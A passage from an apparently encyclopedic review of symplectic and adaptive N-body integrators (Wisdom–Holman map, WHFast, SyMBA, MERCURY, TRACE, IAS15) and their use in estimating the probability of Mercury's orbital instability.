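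Researchers later tried to improve on the map by using more moves per step. Laskar and Philippe Robutel published a family of such methods in 2001. Wisdom compared one of them, SABA₄, with the original map plus a corrector in several thousand simulations of the giant planets, each covering about 5.5 million years. A step of SABA₄ took 4.3 times as long to compute. For the same computing time, the corrected map always had the smaller energy error. Wisdom was testing his own method and concedes that such results depend on the programmer's skill, though he used the same components for both methods.

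High accuracy over a single step may not help much in a chaotic system. Hernandez and Dehnen argue that chaos prevents us from drawing conclusions from exact trajectories over long times, so second-order maps are usually enough. They say a step of about 5% of the shortest orbital period is small enough when no planets come close to each other. That is seven months if Jupiter is the innermost planet and a little over four days if Mercury is.

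Other work tried to make the runs faster or reduce their numerical error. In *A parallel integration method for solar system dynamics*, Saha, Stadel and Tremaine proposed giving each processor a different interval of time instead of a different planet. Rauch and Hamilton combined the Wisdom–Holman map, correctors and control of round-off in a program called HNBody.

### Round-off and WHFast

Most programs for the Wisdom–Holman map had a lasting energy drift, which a symplectic integrator should not have. Rein and Tamayo measured it by simulating the four giant planets with a step of 1.5 days, short enough to make the method's own error very small. In the Mercury program, which used correctors, a steady drift was visible after only 100 Jupiter orbits. Two programs without correctors had a larger bounded error, which hid the drift until about 10,000 orbits. Longer steps don't remove the drift,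 but it takes longer to become visible.

The cause was rounding errors that tended to have the same sign, some of which came from solving Kepler's equation. Programs usually stop iterating when the last change falls below a small threshold, which can leave a consistent error. WHFast, Rein and Tamayo's version of the map, continues until the answer stops changing or starts to alternate between two values. Checking whether two numbers are equal is also faster than computing a relative change.

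Another source of rounding error was adding numbers of very different sizes. For a short step f is close to 1, so storing it directly wastes most of its digits on the 1. WHFast instead computes the small difference f − 1, and sums all the small changes to the position before adding them to it. The third source was the conversion between Jacobi and ordinary coordinates, where two algebraically equivalent formulas produced rounding errors that differed by orders of magnitude.

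With these changes, the energy error of WHFast followed Brouwer's law in the same test, growing as a random walk rather than a steady drift. WHFast was also 1.5 to 5 times faster than the other Wisdom–Holman programs, with the largest gain over the program Mercury at long steps. The better method of solving Kepler's equation made it 50% faster, and the rest of the gain came from merging half steps and avoiding unnecessary conversions.

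Round-off also sets a lower limit on the useful step. Over 1,000 Jupiter orbits, the older programs were most accurate with a step of about four days, a thousandth of Jupiter's period, and less accurate with shorter ones. Four days is also about the longest step that resolves Mercury's orbit properly. Following Mercury more accurately with those programs therefore required a shorter step, which increased the round-off error in the giant planets' orbits. For longer runs, the best step for the giant planets is longer still.

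People still give two reasons for using these methods: they are fast, and their energy error does not grow steadily. *Mercury-Arχes* (2026), which describes a new program for studying how planets form, cites both and puts the speed advantage over conventional integrators at tenfold. It adds that the energy advantage depends on the star's gravity dominating the motion of every planet, which is not the case when two planets pass close to each other.

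## Close encounters and elongated orbits, where the Wisdom–Holman map fails

The Wisdom–Holman map can take long steps because the planets' pulls on each other, which it applies as kicks, are usually hundreds or thousands of times weaker than the Sun's. During a close encounter, the pull between two bodies can exceed the Sun's. Jupiter, for example, pulls harder than the Sun on anything within about 0.16 astronomical units of it (AU, the Earth's average distance from the Sun). A body passing at 5 kilometres per second crosses that region in less than four months. With the one-year step of Wisdom and Holman's billion-year run, the map would usually apply no kick during the crossing, and at most one very large one.

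The map also fails on very elongated orbits, where a body can pass the Sun between two kicks. This failure is more surprising, because the map's drifts follow any two-body orbit exactly, and the other planets' pulls matter least when the body is closest to the Sun.

### Artificial chaos on elongated orbits

The problem came to light in simulations of stars orbiting the centre of a galaxy. Rauch and Holman, in *Dynamical Chaos in the Wisdom-Holman Integrator* (1999), studied it on a simpler case, the Stark problem. A body orbits a fixed centre while a constant force S also pulls it in one direction, like a satellite whose engine never stops firing. For a body of mass 1 the energy is

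H = v²/2 − GM/r − S·x

The exact motion is regular, so any chaos in the computed motion must come from the integrator. If S is weak, the body follows an ellipse that slowly turns and changes shape. If the motion is confined to a plane, this ellipse periodically becomes so thin that the body falls almost straight towards the centre.

They started with an eccentricity of 0.9 and set S to 0.4% of the largest value that keeps the orbit bound. They ran the map with 100 steps per orbit and again with 1,000. In both runs the energy error eventually wandered at random until it was as large as the energy itself, and the body escaped to infinity. With 1,000 steps, the error at first oscillated within narrow limits, then began to wander once the orbit had become too elongated for the step size.

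To judge whether a step is short enough, we can compare it with the time a full revolution would take at the body's angular speed at its closest approach. For an orbit of period T and eccentricity e, this time is

T √[(1 − e)³/(1 + e)]

*TRACE* (Lu, Hernandez and Rein, 2024) cites Wisdom's rule that the step should be at most a sixteenth of the time a full orbit would take at the body's pericentre angular speed. The rule requires about 700 steps per orbit at an eccentricity of 0.9 and about 22,600 at 0.99. A thousand steps per orbit are enough only up to an eccentricity of 0.92.

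Rauch and Holman traced the chaos to step-size resonances, using the overlap criterion from Wisdom and Holman's 1992 paper. A step-size resonance occurs when a whole number of steps takes the same time as a whole number of orbits, so that the kicks recur at the same points of the orbit. An orbit whose period is close to such a match can become trapped, and its period then oscillates slightly around the exact value. Each resonance therefore covers a small range of periods. If the ranges for, say, 100 and 101 steps per orbit overlap, the orbit can wander from one resonance to the next, which makes its motion chaotic.

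The width of each range depends on how sharply the motion varies within an orbit. On a nearly circular orbit, the position varies smoothly, and resonances with many steps per orbit are extremely narrow. On a very elongated orbit, the body turns suddenly near the centre, which keeps resonances wide up to about 3/(1 − e²)^(3/2) steps per orbit, where e is the eccentricity. This is about 1,070 steps at e = 0.99. Beyond that, the resonances shrink exponentially, so a much shorter step restores stability.

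A single resonance can also keep an orbit stable, because the energy errors cancel as the orbital period oscillates. Rauch and Holman found islands of stability around time steps equal to simple fractions of the orbital period, and in some runs inside these islands the energy error stayed bounded for about a billion orbits. Weakening the force S could even make a run unstable by narrowing the island until the chosen step lay outside it. They did not find the islands in the more general problems they tried, so users cannot rely on them.

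They did not think their findings cast doubt on most earlier work, since users had nearly always chosen steps short enough for the orbits they studied. They made an exception for studies of meteorites and comets that fall into the Sun, because the orbits become extremely elongated on the way.

### Steps longer than a planet's orbit

Step-size resonances can also damage orbits that are only moderately elongated. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Planetary Simulations Using the Wisdom–Holman Integrator*, Jonkers (2025) tested the map on the Sun, Neptune and Pluto. Pluto's orbit crosses Neptune's, but a real resonance keeps the two apart. Neptune completes three orbits for every two of Pluto's, and Pluto is always near its farthest point from the Sun when they line up.

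With a step of 10 years, the map reproduced the resonance very accurately. When the step was close to a simple fraction of either planet's period, the error in Pluto's eccentricity usually rose sharply. A step of 82 years, half of Neptune's period, badly distorted the resonance, and a step of 123 years, about half of Pluto's, broke it within 400,000 years. Without the resonance, Pluto can approach Neptune closely, so a badly chosen step can also cause false close encounters. The cause is similar to that of r-RESPA's resonance at half a vibrational period, where regularly timed kicks also add up.

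A step of 180 years, longer than Neptune's orbital period, preserved the resonance fairly well for 200,000 years, but a shorter step of 140 years did not. Jonkers suspects another step-size resonance at 140 years and concludes that success with such long steps depends on luck.

For a system without a resonance (the Sun, Jupiter, Uranus and Pluto), a step of about 1,000 years gave an energy error of about 1%. This figure is misleading, though Jonkers considers it acceptable for some purposes, because the energy of the pull between Jupiter and Uranus is only about 0.002% of the total. The error is therefore hundreds of times larger than the interaction the kicks are meant to represent. Rein and Spiegel (2014), in *IAS15*, give the same warning about steps much longer than Jupiter's period. The total energy stays roughly right because the map solves the two-body orbits exactly, even when it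 gets the planets' effects on each other completely wrong.

### Changing the step without losing the guarantee

Lee, Duncan and Levison warned in 1997 that naively shortening the step whenever two bodies come close destroys the advantages of a symplectic method. With a fixed step h, the modified Hamiltonian of a second-order method is approximately H + h²G, where H is the true energy and G is a function of the positions and momenta. Suppose the program switches to a shorter step k at point A and returns to h at point B. Between A and B it conserves H + k²G instead, so by the end H + h²G has changed by (h² − k²)(G_B − G_A), where G_A and G_B are the values of G at A and B. Unless G_A and G_B are equal, each encounter permanently changes the energy, and over many encounters the changes can add up. Lee and colleagues noted that choosing the step in a time-symmetric way can help, because the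 program then tends to change steps at matching points on the way in and out.

For elongated orbits, Seppo Mikkola had found a way to vary the time step while keeping the method symplectic. His regularized map takes equal steps in a variable s instead of in time, with

ds = dt/r

so each time step is proportional to the distance r from the centre. At an eccentricity of 0.9, the step is 19 times shorter at the nearest point than at the farthest. The method treats time and energy as one more position and momentum, and it is symplectic in this enlarged phase space because the step in s never changes.

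Rauch and Holman enthusiastically recommended the regularized map for elongated orbits. On their Stark orbit, it kept the energy error bounded with 100 steps per orbit, and the motion stayed regular even with fewer than ten. In a test with one disturbing mass, it took about 25% less computing time than the original map because it does not solve Kepler's equation. But its step size depends on r, the distance from the central body, so the step does not shorten when two planets pass close to each other far from the Sun.

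SyMBA, a program for close encounters, shortens the step by a different route. Martin Duncan, Harold Levison and Man Hoi Lee described it in *A Multiple Time Step Symplectic Algorithm for Integrating Close Encounters* (1998). They built on a method that Robert Skeel and Jeffrey Biesiadecki had published in 1994, a year after warning molecular dynamicists about multiple time steps. Like r-RESPA, SyMBA divides a force by distance and applies each part at its own interval:

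1. Surround each planet with a series of nested shells, and divide its pull on other planets into parts F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. F₀ contains the whole pull at long range. Each later part acts only within a limited range of distances closer in, and fades smoothly into the parts on either side.
2. Apply F₀ as a kick at the ordinary step h.
3. When another planet enters the next shell, divide the step into a whole number of shorter ones and apply F₁ at each of them. If it comes closer still, divide these steps again for F₂, and continue in the same way.
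4. Between kicks, move each planet along its two-body orbit around the Sun.

SyMBA stays symplectic because it applies each part of the force at a fixed interval. In effect, it always takes the shortest steps. When two bodies are far apart, the kicks for the inner shells are zero, so the program can skip them and merge the short orbital moves between them into one.

Rauch and Holman tested this division of the force on a body moving around two fixed masses, one with a hundredth of the other's mass. The run took only 20% longer than with the plain map if the body stayed away from the smaller mass, but more than 14 times as long if the body had frequent close encounters with it. Even then, the energy jumped whenever the body passed within about a thousandth of the orbit's size. They improved the method by making the smaller mass the centre of the two-body orbit during the closest passages,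 and by using Mikkola's regularized steps and a smoother division of the force. Their version handled the encounters but needed about 20 times as much computation as the plain map, and a slow drift had appeared by the end.

### MERCURY and the problem of the moving Sun

John Chambers kept the step fixed and changed the division of the energy. *A hybrid symplectic integrator that permits close encounters between massive bodies* (1999) describes the method, which he built into MERCURY, the program whose round-off drift Rein and Tamayo later measured. For two planets of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance d, it divides the energy of their mutual pull into

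−(1 − K)Gm₁m₂/d and −K Gm₁m₂/d

K depends only on the distance d between two planets, and rises smoothly from 0 when they are far apart to 1 when they are close. The part of their interaction energy weighted by 1 − K remains in the kicks, and the part weighted by K joins the orbital motion. The kicks therefore stay small during an encounter, and the two parts always add up to the true interaction energy.

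During an encounter, the orbital motion of the two planets can no longer be calculated from a formula, because it includes their pull on each other. MERCURY solves it with the Bulirsch–Stoer method, a conventional integrator that repeats a step with finer and finer subdivisions and extrapolates to an infinitely fine one. The whole step is symplectic as long as this solution is accurate enough. Beust (2003) notes that the change slows the program significantly.

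Jacobi coordinates require a fixed order of planets from the inside outwards, and close encounters can change that order. As Hernandez and Dehnen explain, SyMBA and MERCURY therefore use democratic heliocentric coordinates, which give each planet's position relative to the Sun and its momentum relative to the centre of mass of the whole system. Because of these coordinates, both programs have trouble when a planet passes close to the star.

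In these coordinates even a single planet does not follow its ellipse exactly, because the program accounts for the Sun's motion in a separate move. This move shifts all the planets by h times their total momentum divided by the Sun's mass. When a massive planet passes close to the star at high speed, the shift becomes large and the division into separate moves becomes inaccurate. Levison and Duncan published a variant of SyMBA in 2000 that handles such passages, but according to Beust it takes more computing time.

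Jonkers measured both sides of this trade-off. For Jupiter, Uranus and Pluto, whose orbits lie one inside another, democratic heliocentric coordinates gave an energy error almost 100 times larger than Jacobi coordinates did. For Neptune and Pluto, whose orbits cross, democratic heliocentric coordinates gave an error in Pluto's eccentricity about 100 times smaller, as long as the steps were short.

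### TRACE: reversible instead of symplectic

Lu and colleagues gave up symplecticity and aimed for time reversibility. Their program, TRACE, uses the map when the planets are well separated and a conventional integrator, normally Bulirsch–Stoer, for encounters. K is now either 0 or 1, with nothing in between. A switch this abrupt usually causes large errors in the long run, so TRACE checks every step at both ends, following a scheme by Hernandez and Dehnen:

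1. Before the step, look for encounters. Two planets count as having one if they come within 3r(m/3M)^(1/3) of each other, which is about 1.1 AU for Jupiter. Here r is a planet's distance from the star, m is its mass and M is the star's, and the program uses whichever planet gives the larger limit.
2. Take the step, using the conventional integrator only for the planets in an encounter.
3. Look again. If a new encounter has appeared, go back and repeat the step, treating those planets as having an encounter from the start.

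TRACE therefore accepts a step of the plain map only if there is no encounter at either end. It would make the same choices if all velocities were reversed, so it usually switches integrators at matching points on the way into and out of an encounter. Typically, it has to repeat at most a few per cent of steps. If a planet passes too close to the star, TRACE uses the conventional integrator for the whole system during that step. The program is not perfectly reversible, because it misses some ambiguous cases and because round-off and collisions are irreversible.

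Reversibility also lets TRACE adapt to changes in the system. MERCURIUS, a newer version of MERCURY's method, has to fix each planet's encounter distance at the start of the run to remain symplectic. If a planet later moves outwards, where its gravity dominates a larger region, MERCURIUS can miss encounters.

Lu and colleagues compared the programs on three problems. In the first, a massless particle switched repeatedly between orbiting the Sun and orbiting Jupiter over 5,000 of Jupiter's orbits. In the second, Saturn followed an orbit of eccentricity 0.99, at right angles to Jupiter's, for 300 revolutions. In the third, three Jupiter-mass planets started so close together that they soon scattered one another, in 500 slightly different runs of 10 million years each. The table gives the relative errors in energy or, for the massless particle, in the Jacobi constant, a similar quantity that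 the particle conserves if Jupiter's orbit is circular.

| Method | Particle near Jupiter, average | Elongated Saturn | Three Jupiters, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom–Holman map | fails at once | fails at once | not tested |
| MERCURIUS | 0.000003 | more than 0.1 | 0.72 |
| TRACE | 0.000006 | less than 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Bulirsch–Stoer | not tested | smaller than TRACE's, but drifting | 0.0001 |
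| IAS15 | not tested | not tested | about 10⁻¹¹ |

In the particle test, TRACE was 12 times faster than MERCURIUS with a similar error. The Saturn test used a step of 55 days, although a full revolution at Saturn's closest-approach speed would take only about 8 days. The plain Wisdom–Holman map needed a step of less than four hours, and far more computing time, to match TRACE's accuracy there.

With three Jupiters, the energy errors were large even for TRACE, whose worst run was off by about half. However, Lu and colleagues wanted statistics from these chaotic systems, and TRACE matched IAS15 on the number of surviving planets and the shapes of their orbits in about a fifteenth of the time. MERCURIUS ejected too many planets. TRACE had a much smaller advantage over Bulirsch–Stoer, an ordinary integrator. It was only 1.7 times faster, and its median energy error was about 300 times larger.

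### IAS15: a drift too small to see

IAS15, by Hanno Rein and David Spiegel, makes no attempt to be symplectic or reversible. It is a predictor–corrector method, the kind that Verlet's rule displaced in molecular dynamics, but of 15th order. Within each step it approximates the acceleration of every body by

f₀ + b₀τ + b₁τ² + … + b₆τ⁷

where f₀ is the acceleration at the start and τ runs from 0 to 1 over the step. The program evaluates the forces at seven carefully spaced moments within the step to find the coefficients b₀ to b₆, and integrates the formula to obtain velocities and positions. Like Rahman's program, it repeats the correction, but it continues until the answer stops changing, usually after two rounds. A step therefore takes about 15 force evaluations.

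The last coefficient, b₆, shows whether the step was short enough. If the acceleration varies smoothly, b₆ is tiny, and during an encounter it grows. The program compares the ratio of b₆ to the acceleration with a target of 10⁻⁹ and calculates the step it should have taken:

new step = old step × (10⁻⁹/ratio)^(1/7)

If the old step was longer than this, the program rejects it and tries again. The ratio does not depend on the units of length or mass, whereas an older 15th-order program, RADAU, could fail if the user changed units.

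IAS15 is not symplectic, so its energy error grows steadily. Rein and Spiegel made this drift smaller than the round-off error. They aimed for an error of about 10⁻²⁸ per step, which would stay below the 16th digit even if it had the same sign for ten billion orbits. This is feasible because the error of one step is proportional to the 16th power of the step length, so a step six times shorter reduces the error by a factor of nearly three trillion. The program also tracks the digits lost in each addition, and varying the step makes the remaining rounding errors more random.

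In simulations of the outer planets lasting a billion Jupiter orbits, IAS15's energy error followed Brouwer's law, while that of MERCURY's version of the Wisdom–Holman map drifted steadily. Rein and Spiegel concluded that IAS15 preserves the properties of a Hamiltonian system better than the "nominally symplectic" programs they tested. A year later, WHFast largely removed the map's steady drift in energy error.

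IAS15 also handled the cases where the Wisdom–Holman map fails. In a simulation of 100 comets on Jupiter-crossing orbits of eccentricity 0.95, some passing within about ten Jupiter radii of the planet, it conserved the Jacobi constant to one part in 10¹⁴. In a simulation of three equal-mass stars, whose mutual gravity drove one orbit to an eccentricity of 0.992, its energy error was about 10⁻¹². The map is unsuitable for such a system because no single body dominates it.

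### Which method to use

The choice between IAS15 and the map depends on the accuracy required. In simulations of the outer planets lasting 100 Jupiter orbits, Rein and Spiegel found IAS15 faster than the plain map for energy errors below 10⁻⁶, and faster than the map with correctors for errors below 10⁻⁸. The map was faster when larger errors were acceptable. At about 100 steps per orbit, IAS15 needs roughly 1,500 force evaluations for each revolution of Jupiter, whereas the map with a one-year step needs 12. The map therefore remains attractive for runs of billions of years in which the planets stay apart.

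Lu and colleagues gave similar advice in 2024. They recommend WHFast for planets without close encounters, IAS15 when high accuracy matters most, and TRACE for systems with encounters when speed matters more than accuracy, especially for large sets of chaotic runs. They found TRACE better than MERCURIUS in all their tests and planned to retire MERCURIUS. In simulations with a thousand small bodies around the Earth, TRACE lost its speed advantage because some body was almost always near the centre, so the program kept switching to the conventional integrator. Turning off the check for bodies passing near the centre made TRACE 41 times faster than MERCURIUS, with roughly the same energy error. Dense star clusters have no dominant central body, and programs that simulate them commonly vary the time step, as *Reversible time-step adaptation for the integration of few-body systems* (2022) notes.

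The map can still work on elongated orbits. *REBOUNDx* (2019) points out that IAS15 can be faster on very elongated orbits, where the map needs a tiny step throughout the run. But Lu and colleagues also simulated a planet whose orbit was repeatedly stretched and made round again by a distant, tilted companion. WHFast in Jacobi coordinates matched IAS15's result in 7 seconds instead of 285. TRACE took 20 seconds and got the planet's later orbit wrong, and WHFast in democratic heliocentric coordinates soon ejected the planet. The run covered only two cycles of stretching and the disturbing force was weak, so the kind of chaos that Rauch and Holman found may not have had time to develop.

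## Searching for Mercury's instability

Programs that can handle close encounters let astronomers study whether planets in the solar system could ever collide. Mercury is the most likely to do so. Its orbit now has an eccentricity of 0.21 and reaches 0.47 AU from the Sun at its farthest point, inside Venus's orbit at 0.72 AU. At an eccentricity of about 0.85, the two planets can meet. Only about one simulation in a hundred reaches that eccentricity within five billion years, roughly the time left before the Sun becomes a red giant. Astronomers who wanted to study such an event therefore began using their simulators to search for it.

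### How Mercury's orbit could stretch

The other planets slowly turn the long axis of Mercury's orbit, by about 5.8 arcseconds a year (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Jupiter's long axis turns at about 4.2 arcseconds a year. Because the rates differ, the angle between the two axes goes through a full cycle about every 800,000 years, and the pull that stretches Mercury's orbit during one part of the cycle makes it rounder again during another. If Mercury's rate fell to Jupiter's, the angle would stop changing and the stretching would accumulate. In the standard approximate theory, Jupiter's effect on Mercury's eccentricity is proportional to

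1/(g₁ − g₅)

where g₁ and g₅ are the two rates. Batygin and Laughlin (2008), in *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System*, analysed a simulation in which this happened. The difference between the rates shrank to 0.05 arcseconds a year, the angle between the axes stayed within a narrow range for about three million years, and Mercury's eccentricity rose above 0.6. Most of the effect reached Mercury through Venus, because the direction of Venus's orbit varies partly at Jupiter's rate.

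This is rare for two reasons. First, general relativity contributes 0.43 of Mercury's 5.8 arcseconds, which widens the gap between the rates from 1.16 to 1.59. Second, Mercury has to lose angular momentum, which is proportional to √(1 − e²) for an orbit of fixed size. Going from an eccentricity of 0.21 to 0.85 removes 46% of it. The outer planets exchange hardly any angular momentum with the inner ones, so Venus, Earth and Mars have to absorb nearly all of what Mercury loses by moving to rounder orbits, which limits how eccentric Mercury's orbit can become.

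The gap can still close because the inner planets move chaotically, so Mercury's rate and eccentricity wander. *Chaotic Disintegration of the Inner Solar System* describes this with a simple analytical model in which Mercury's orbit stays bounded for a very long time and then suddenly becomes unbounded. Chaos also rules out a forecast, so a simulation of five billion years shows only one of many possible futures. Laskar (1996), in *Marginal stability and chaos in the solar system*, calculated that an error of 15 metres in Earth's position grows to 150 million kilometres in 100 million years.

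### Laskar's search

Laskar simplified the averaged equations of his 1989 study to about 50,000 terms so that a workstation could simulate a billion years in about a day. He first ran them from 10 billion years in the past to 15 billion in the future. Mercury's eccentricity reached 0.5 at one point, too low for the planet to cross Venus's orbit. Several more runs, with Earth's starting position shifted by about 150 metres, gave similar results. Laskar remarked that if Mercury could easily be lost, its survival would be hard to explain.

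He then decided to "guide Mercury somewhat towards the exit". His first search ran backwards in time, which is just as informative about where chaos can lead:

1. Run the model for 2 billion years without interfering.
2. From there, run four copies for 500 million years each, with Earth shifted by 150 metres in a different direction in each copy.
3. Keep the copy in which Mercury's eccentricity rose highest, up to the nearest whole million years, and discard the others.
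4. Start four new copies from that point and repeat.

After 18 rounds, Mercury's eccentricity came close to 1 about 6 billion years in the past. A second search ran forwards with shifts of 15 metres, and after 13 rounds the orbits of Mercury and Venus crossed about 3.5 billion years from now. Laskar published the result in *Large-scale chaos in the solar system* (1994).

Even with the shifts, each selected path is as compatible with what astronomers know about the planets as an undisturbed run. Small differences grow exponentially, so a shift of 150 metres after 2 billion years corresponds to a change in today's positions far smaller than an atomic nucleus.

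The search does not measure how likely the outcome is, as Laskar stressed. Choosing one of four copies 13 times allows 4¹³, or about 67 million, different paths. We cannot take one in 67 million as the probability of a collision, because many of the discarded paths might also have led to one. Later simulations without selection gave a probability of about 0.2% for instability within 3.5 billion years, which is more than 100,000 times higher than one in 67 million.

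The search also took the model to high eccentricities, where it was least accurate. Laskar's averaged equations came from series that stopped at the fifth power of eccentricity and inclination. The omitted powers of eccentricity are at least 4,000 times larger at an eccentricity of 0.8 than at 0.2. Laskar acknowledged that the equations no longer described Mercury's motion well at very high eccentricity, and he expected the full equations to be even more chaotic.

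### The same search with the full equations

Batygin and Laughlin repeated the search with Newton's full equations, using Chambers's hybrid program, MERCURY. A single run of 20 billion years with an 8-day step had shown no instability. For the search, they ran five copies per round, one unshifted and four with Earth shifted, and again kept the copy in which Mercury's eccentricity was highest.

With shifts of 150 metres, Mercury's eccentricity was 0.29 after the first round and 0.44 after the second. In the third round, Mars left the solar system after 822 million years, and Mercury hit Venus after about 862 million. With shifts of 15 metres, the search took four rounds, and Mercury fell into the Sun after 1.261 billion years.

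Batygin and Laughlin knew that the search might be selecting for numerical errors, so they required total energy to be conserved to within one part in 10⁸ and total angular momentum to within one part in 10¹⁰. If a round failed this test, they reran it with a shorter step, and over the search the step fell from 3 days to 1.2. They computed the last round of each search entirely with the non-symplectic Bulirsch–Stoer method.

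They also reran the 22 million years of the 150-metre search in which Mercury's orbit became unstable, once with a symplectic step of half a day and once with Bulirsch–Stoer. Both runs gave almost the same rise in eccentricity, as did eight runs that started with Mercury moved by 15 or 150 metres. The same tests on the other search reproduced its result.

When Batygin and Laughlin added general relativity just before Mercury became unstable, the instability disappeared. The searches had therefore found real behaviour of the Newtonian equations, but those equations leave out an effect that matters for this event. They pointed out that relativity would probably delay the instability rather than prevent it, since they had added it to a system that had evolved without it.

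They also searched for instability in Uranus's orbit by keeping the copies in which that orbit was most elongated. Over ten rounds covering 24 billion years, its eccentricity rose no higher than 0.078. Selecting for an outcome therefore does not necessarily produce it, at least for planets whose orbits are easy to compute accurately.

### Counting without selection

To estimate the probability of instability, astronomers ran large sets of simulations and continued all of them. Laskar (2008) did this with averaged equations in *Chaotic diffusion in the Solar System* and estimated a 1–2% chance that Mercury's eccentricity would exceed 0.6 within five billion years.

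Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau then ran 2,501 simulations using the full equations and including general relativity and the Moon. The starting size of Mercury's orbit differed by only 0.38 millimetres between simulations. *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (2009), a page from Laskar's institute, IMCCE, reports that each run took nearly four months and the whole set took 7 million processor hours. Mercury's eccentricity rose greatly in about 1% of the runs. In one, Mercury collided with Venus after 1.76 billion years, and in another, Mars passed within 800 kilometres of Earth after 3.34 billion years, according to Science News' *Solar system's future could be bumpy*.

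Laskar and Gastineau ran 201 variations of the Mars–Earth encounter. Mars left the solar system in five, and the rest ended in collisions within 100 million years, 48 of them involving Earth. These proportions apply only once the inner solar system has become unstable in this way, which happened in one of 2,501 runs. The overall chance of such a collision with Earth would therefore be about one in 10,000, but this estimate rests on that single run.

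Zeebe (2015), in *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior*, ran 1,600 simulations that also included relativity. He shortened the time step as Mercury's eccentricity rose and switched to the Bulirsch–Stoer method at about 0.8. Mercury's eccentricity reached that value in ten runs, or 0.6%. Mercury hit Venus in seven of them and the Sun in three. Laskar and Gastineau had found 20 such runs, or 0.8%, and the difference is well within what chance would produce. Zeebe estimated that narrowing the uncertainty to 0.1 percentage points would take at least 20,000 runs.

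### Rare-event sampling

Unselected runs are even less efficient for earlier dates. Within the first three billion years, Laskar and Gastineau had only two unstable runs and Zeebe one. Abbot, Webber and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Event Sampling Improves Mercury Instability Statistics*, combined selection with a record of how much each selected run should count. They started with 1,008 equally weighted simulations and proceeded as follows:

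1. Every 200 million years, starting a billion years before the date of interest, pause all the runs and give each a score that indicates how close it is to instability.
2. Rank the runs. Duplicate some of those that have risen in the ranking and stop some of those that have fallen, choosing at random but with odds that favour the risers.
3. Divide a run's weight among its copies, and adjust the weights of the surviving runs to account for those that stopped.
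4. Shift Mercury slightly in each copy, at a scale of 1 centimetre, and continue.
5. Add up the weights of the runs that become unstable. The total is the estimated probability.

For example, if a run with a weight of 1/1,000 splits into four copies and one of them ends in a close encounter, that copy adds 1/4,000 to the probability. The searches by Laskar and by Batygin and Laughlin kept only the best copy and recorded no weights, so nobody could recover the probability.

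Abbot and colleagues scored simulations by how much the smallest distance between the orbits of Mercury and Venus had varied over 400 million years. The correlation between this variation and instability 400–800 million years later was 0.26, compared with 0.10 for Mercury's typical eccentricity. Eccentricity was the more obvious score, but it was a poor guide because most instabilities came suddenly.

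They estimated the probability of instability within two billion years at about one in 10,000. For times near two billion years, their method needed 10 to 100 times less computation than unselected runs, depending on how they calculated the uncertainty. The method gives an unbiased estimate only of what the simulator would do. They used a fixed step of 8.06 days throughout and wrote that this might not be accurate at high eccentricity.

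### Selection and the integrator's errors

As an orbit stretches, the Wisdom–Holman map needs ever shorter steps. For Mercury, Wisdom's rule from the previous section gives these limits:

| Eccentricity | Longest step |
|---|---|
| 0.21 | 3.5 days |
| 0.40 | 2.2 days |
| 0.55 | 1.3 days |
| 0.70 | 17 hours |
| 0.85 | 6 hours |
| 0.95 | 1 hour |

A search for elongated orbits therefore also selects the states in which the integrator is least reliable. If a numerical error stretches Mercury's orbit in one copy, the search keeps that copy and starts the next round from it. The stretched orbit then needs an even shorter time step.

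Errors too rare to matter in an ordinary set of runs can matter in a rare-event search. Suppose an integrator falsely destabilizes Mercury within two billion years in one run out of 10,000. A set of 1,000 runs would probably contain no such case. But if the true rate is about three in 10,000, a quarter of the instabilities found in a rare-event search would be false, and the weights would not show this.

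*Stepsize errors in the N-body problem* (Hernandez, Zeebe and Hadden, 2021) found that none of the existing sets of runs fully obeyed the rule. Abbot and colleagues' step of 8.06 days was more than twice the limit even at Mercury's present eccentricity. Laskar and Gastineau used a step of 9.13 days, but their integrator divides each step into shorter orbital moves, so Hernandez and colleagues counted it as about 5.3 days. They judged Zeebe's runs the most reliable, followed by Laskar and Gastineau's. The estimated probability of instability was lowest in Zeebe's runs and highest in Abbot and colleagues', as expected if long steps add false chaos.

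Hernandez and colleagues also compared Mercury's eccentricity in Abbot and colleagues' runs with that in Zeebe's. The two distributions mostly differed by more than chance would explain before 3.5 billion years, and mostly agreed afterwards. The probabilities of instability, however, agreed early and differed late. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the step size caused the differences, but this mixed pattern does not prove it. The two sets of runs also differed in their treatment of relativity and in whether they included Pluto.

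Raising the map's order did not solve the problem. In tests that started with Mercury at an eccentricity of 0.84, second-order and fourth-order versions both began to fail at about the step size given by Wisdom's rule. A higher order reduces the ordinary error of each step but does not help the program resolve the part of the orbit closest to the Sun.

Hernandez and Hadden then joined Abbot for a larger test, reported in *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics* (Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). They ran two new sets of 2,750 simulations, one with a fixed step of 3.16 days and the other with a step that halved whenever Mercury was about to break the rule. Both sets used the same planets and the same simple treatment of relativity as the 2021 runs.

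| Set of runs | Number | Step at first | Step at high eccentricity | Unstable within 5 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laskar and Gastineau, 2009 | 2,501 | 9.13 days | shorter above 0.4, length not stated | 0.8% |
| Zeebe, 2015 | 1,600 | 4 days | 1 day, then 6 hours, then Bulirsch–Stoer | 0.6% |
| Abbot and colleagues, 2021 | 1,008 | 8.06 days | unchanged | 1.2% |
| Abbot and colleagues, 2022, fixed | 2,750 | 3.16 days | unchanged | about 1% |
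| Abbot and colleagues, 2022, variable | 2,750 | within the rule | within the rule | about 1% |

The two new sets agreed statistically with each other and with the sets from Laskar and Gastineau and from Zeebe. The 2021 set differed from all but the variable-step set at some point between 3.75 and 4.75 billion years. The most likely cause is its long time step, since the new sets used the same physical model. The evidence is not strong, though, because comparing sets at many times with a 5% significance threshold will sometimes produce a significant difference by chance.

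Combining the four consistent sets gave 9,601 runs. The probability of instability is roughly one in 9,000 within the next billion years and three in 10,000 within two billion, and it grows about tenfold every two billion years. The two-billion-year figure is about three times the rounded estimate from rare-event sampling, which came from several searches aimed at different dates. Abbot and colleagues found that the search aimed at 2.8 billion years agreed with the new figure, while the one aimed at 2.4 billion gave a probability about ten times lower. The 2.4-billion-year search contained only one instability in the first two billion years, so its estimate was very uncertain.

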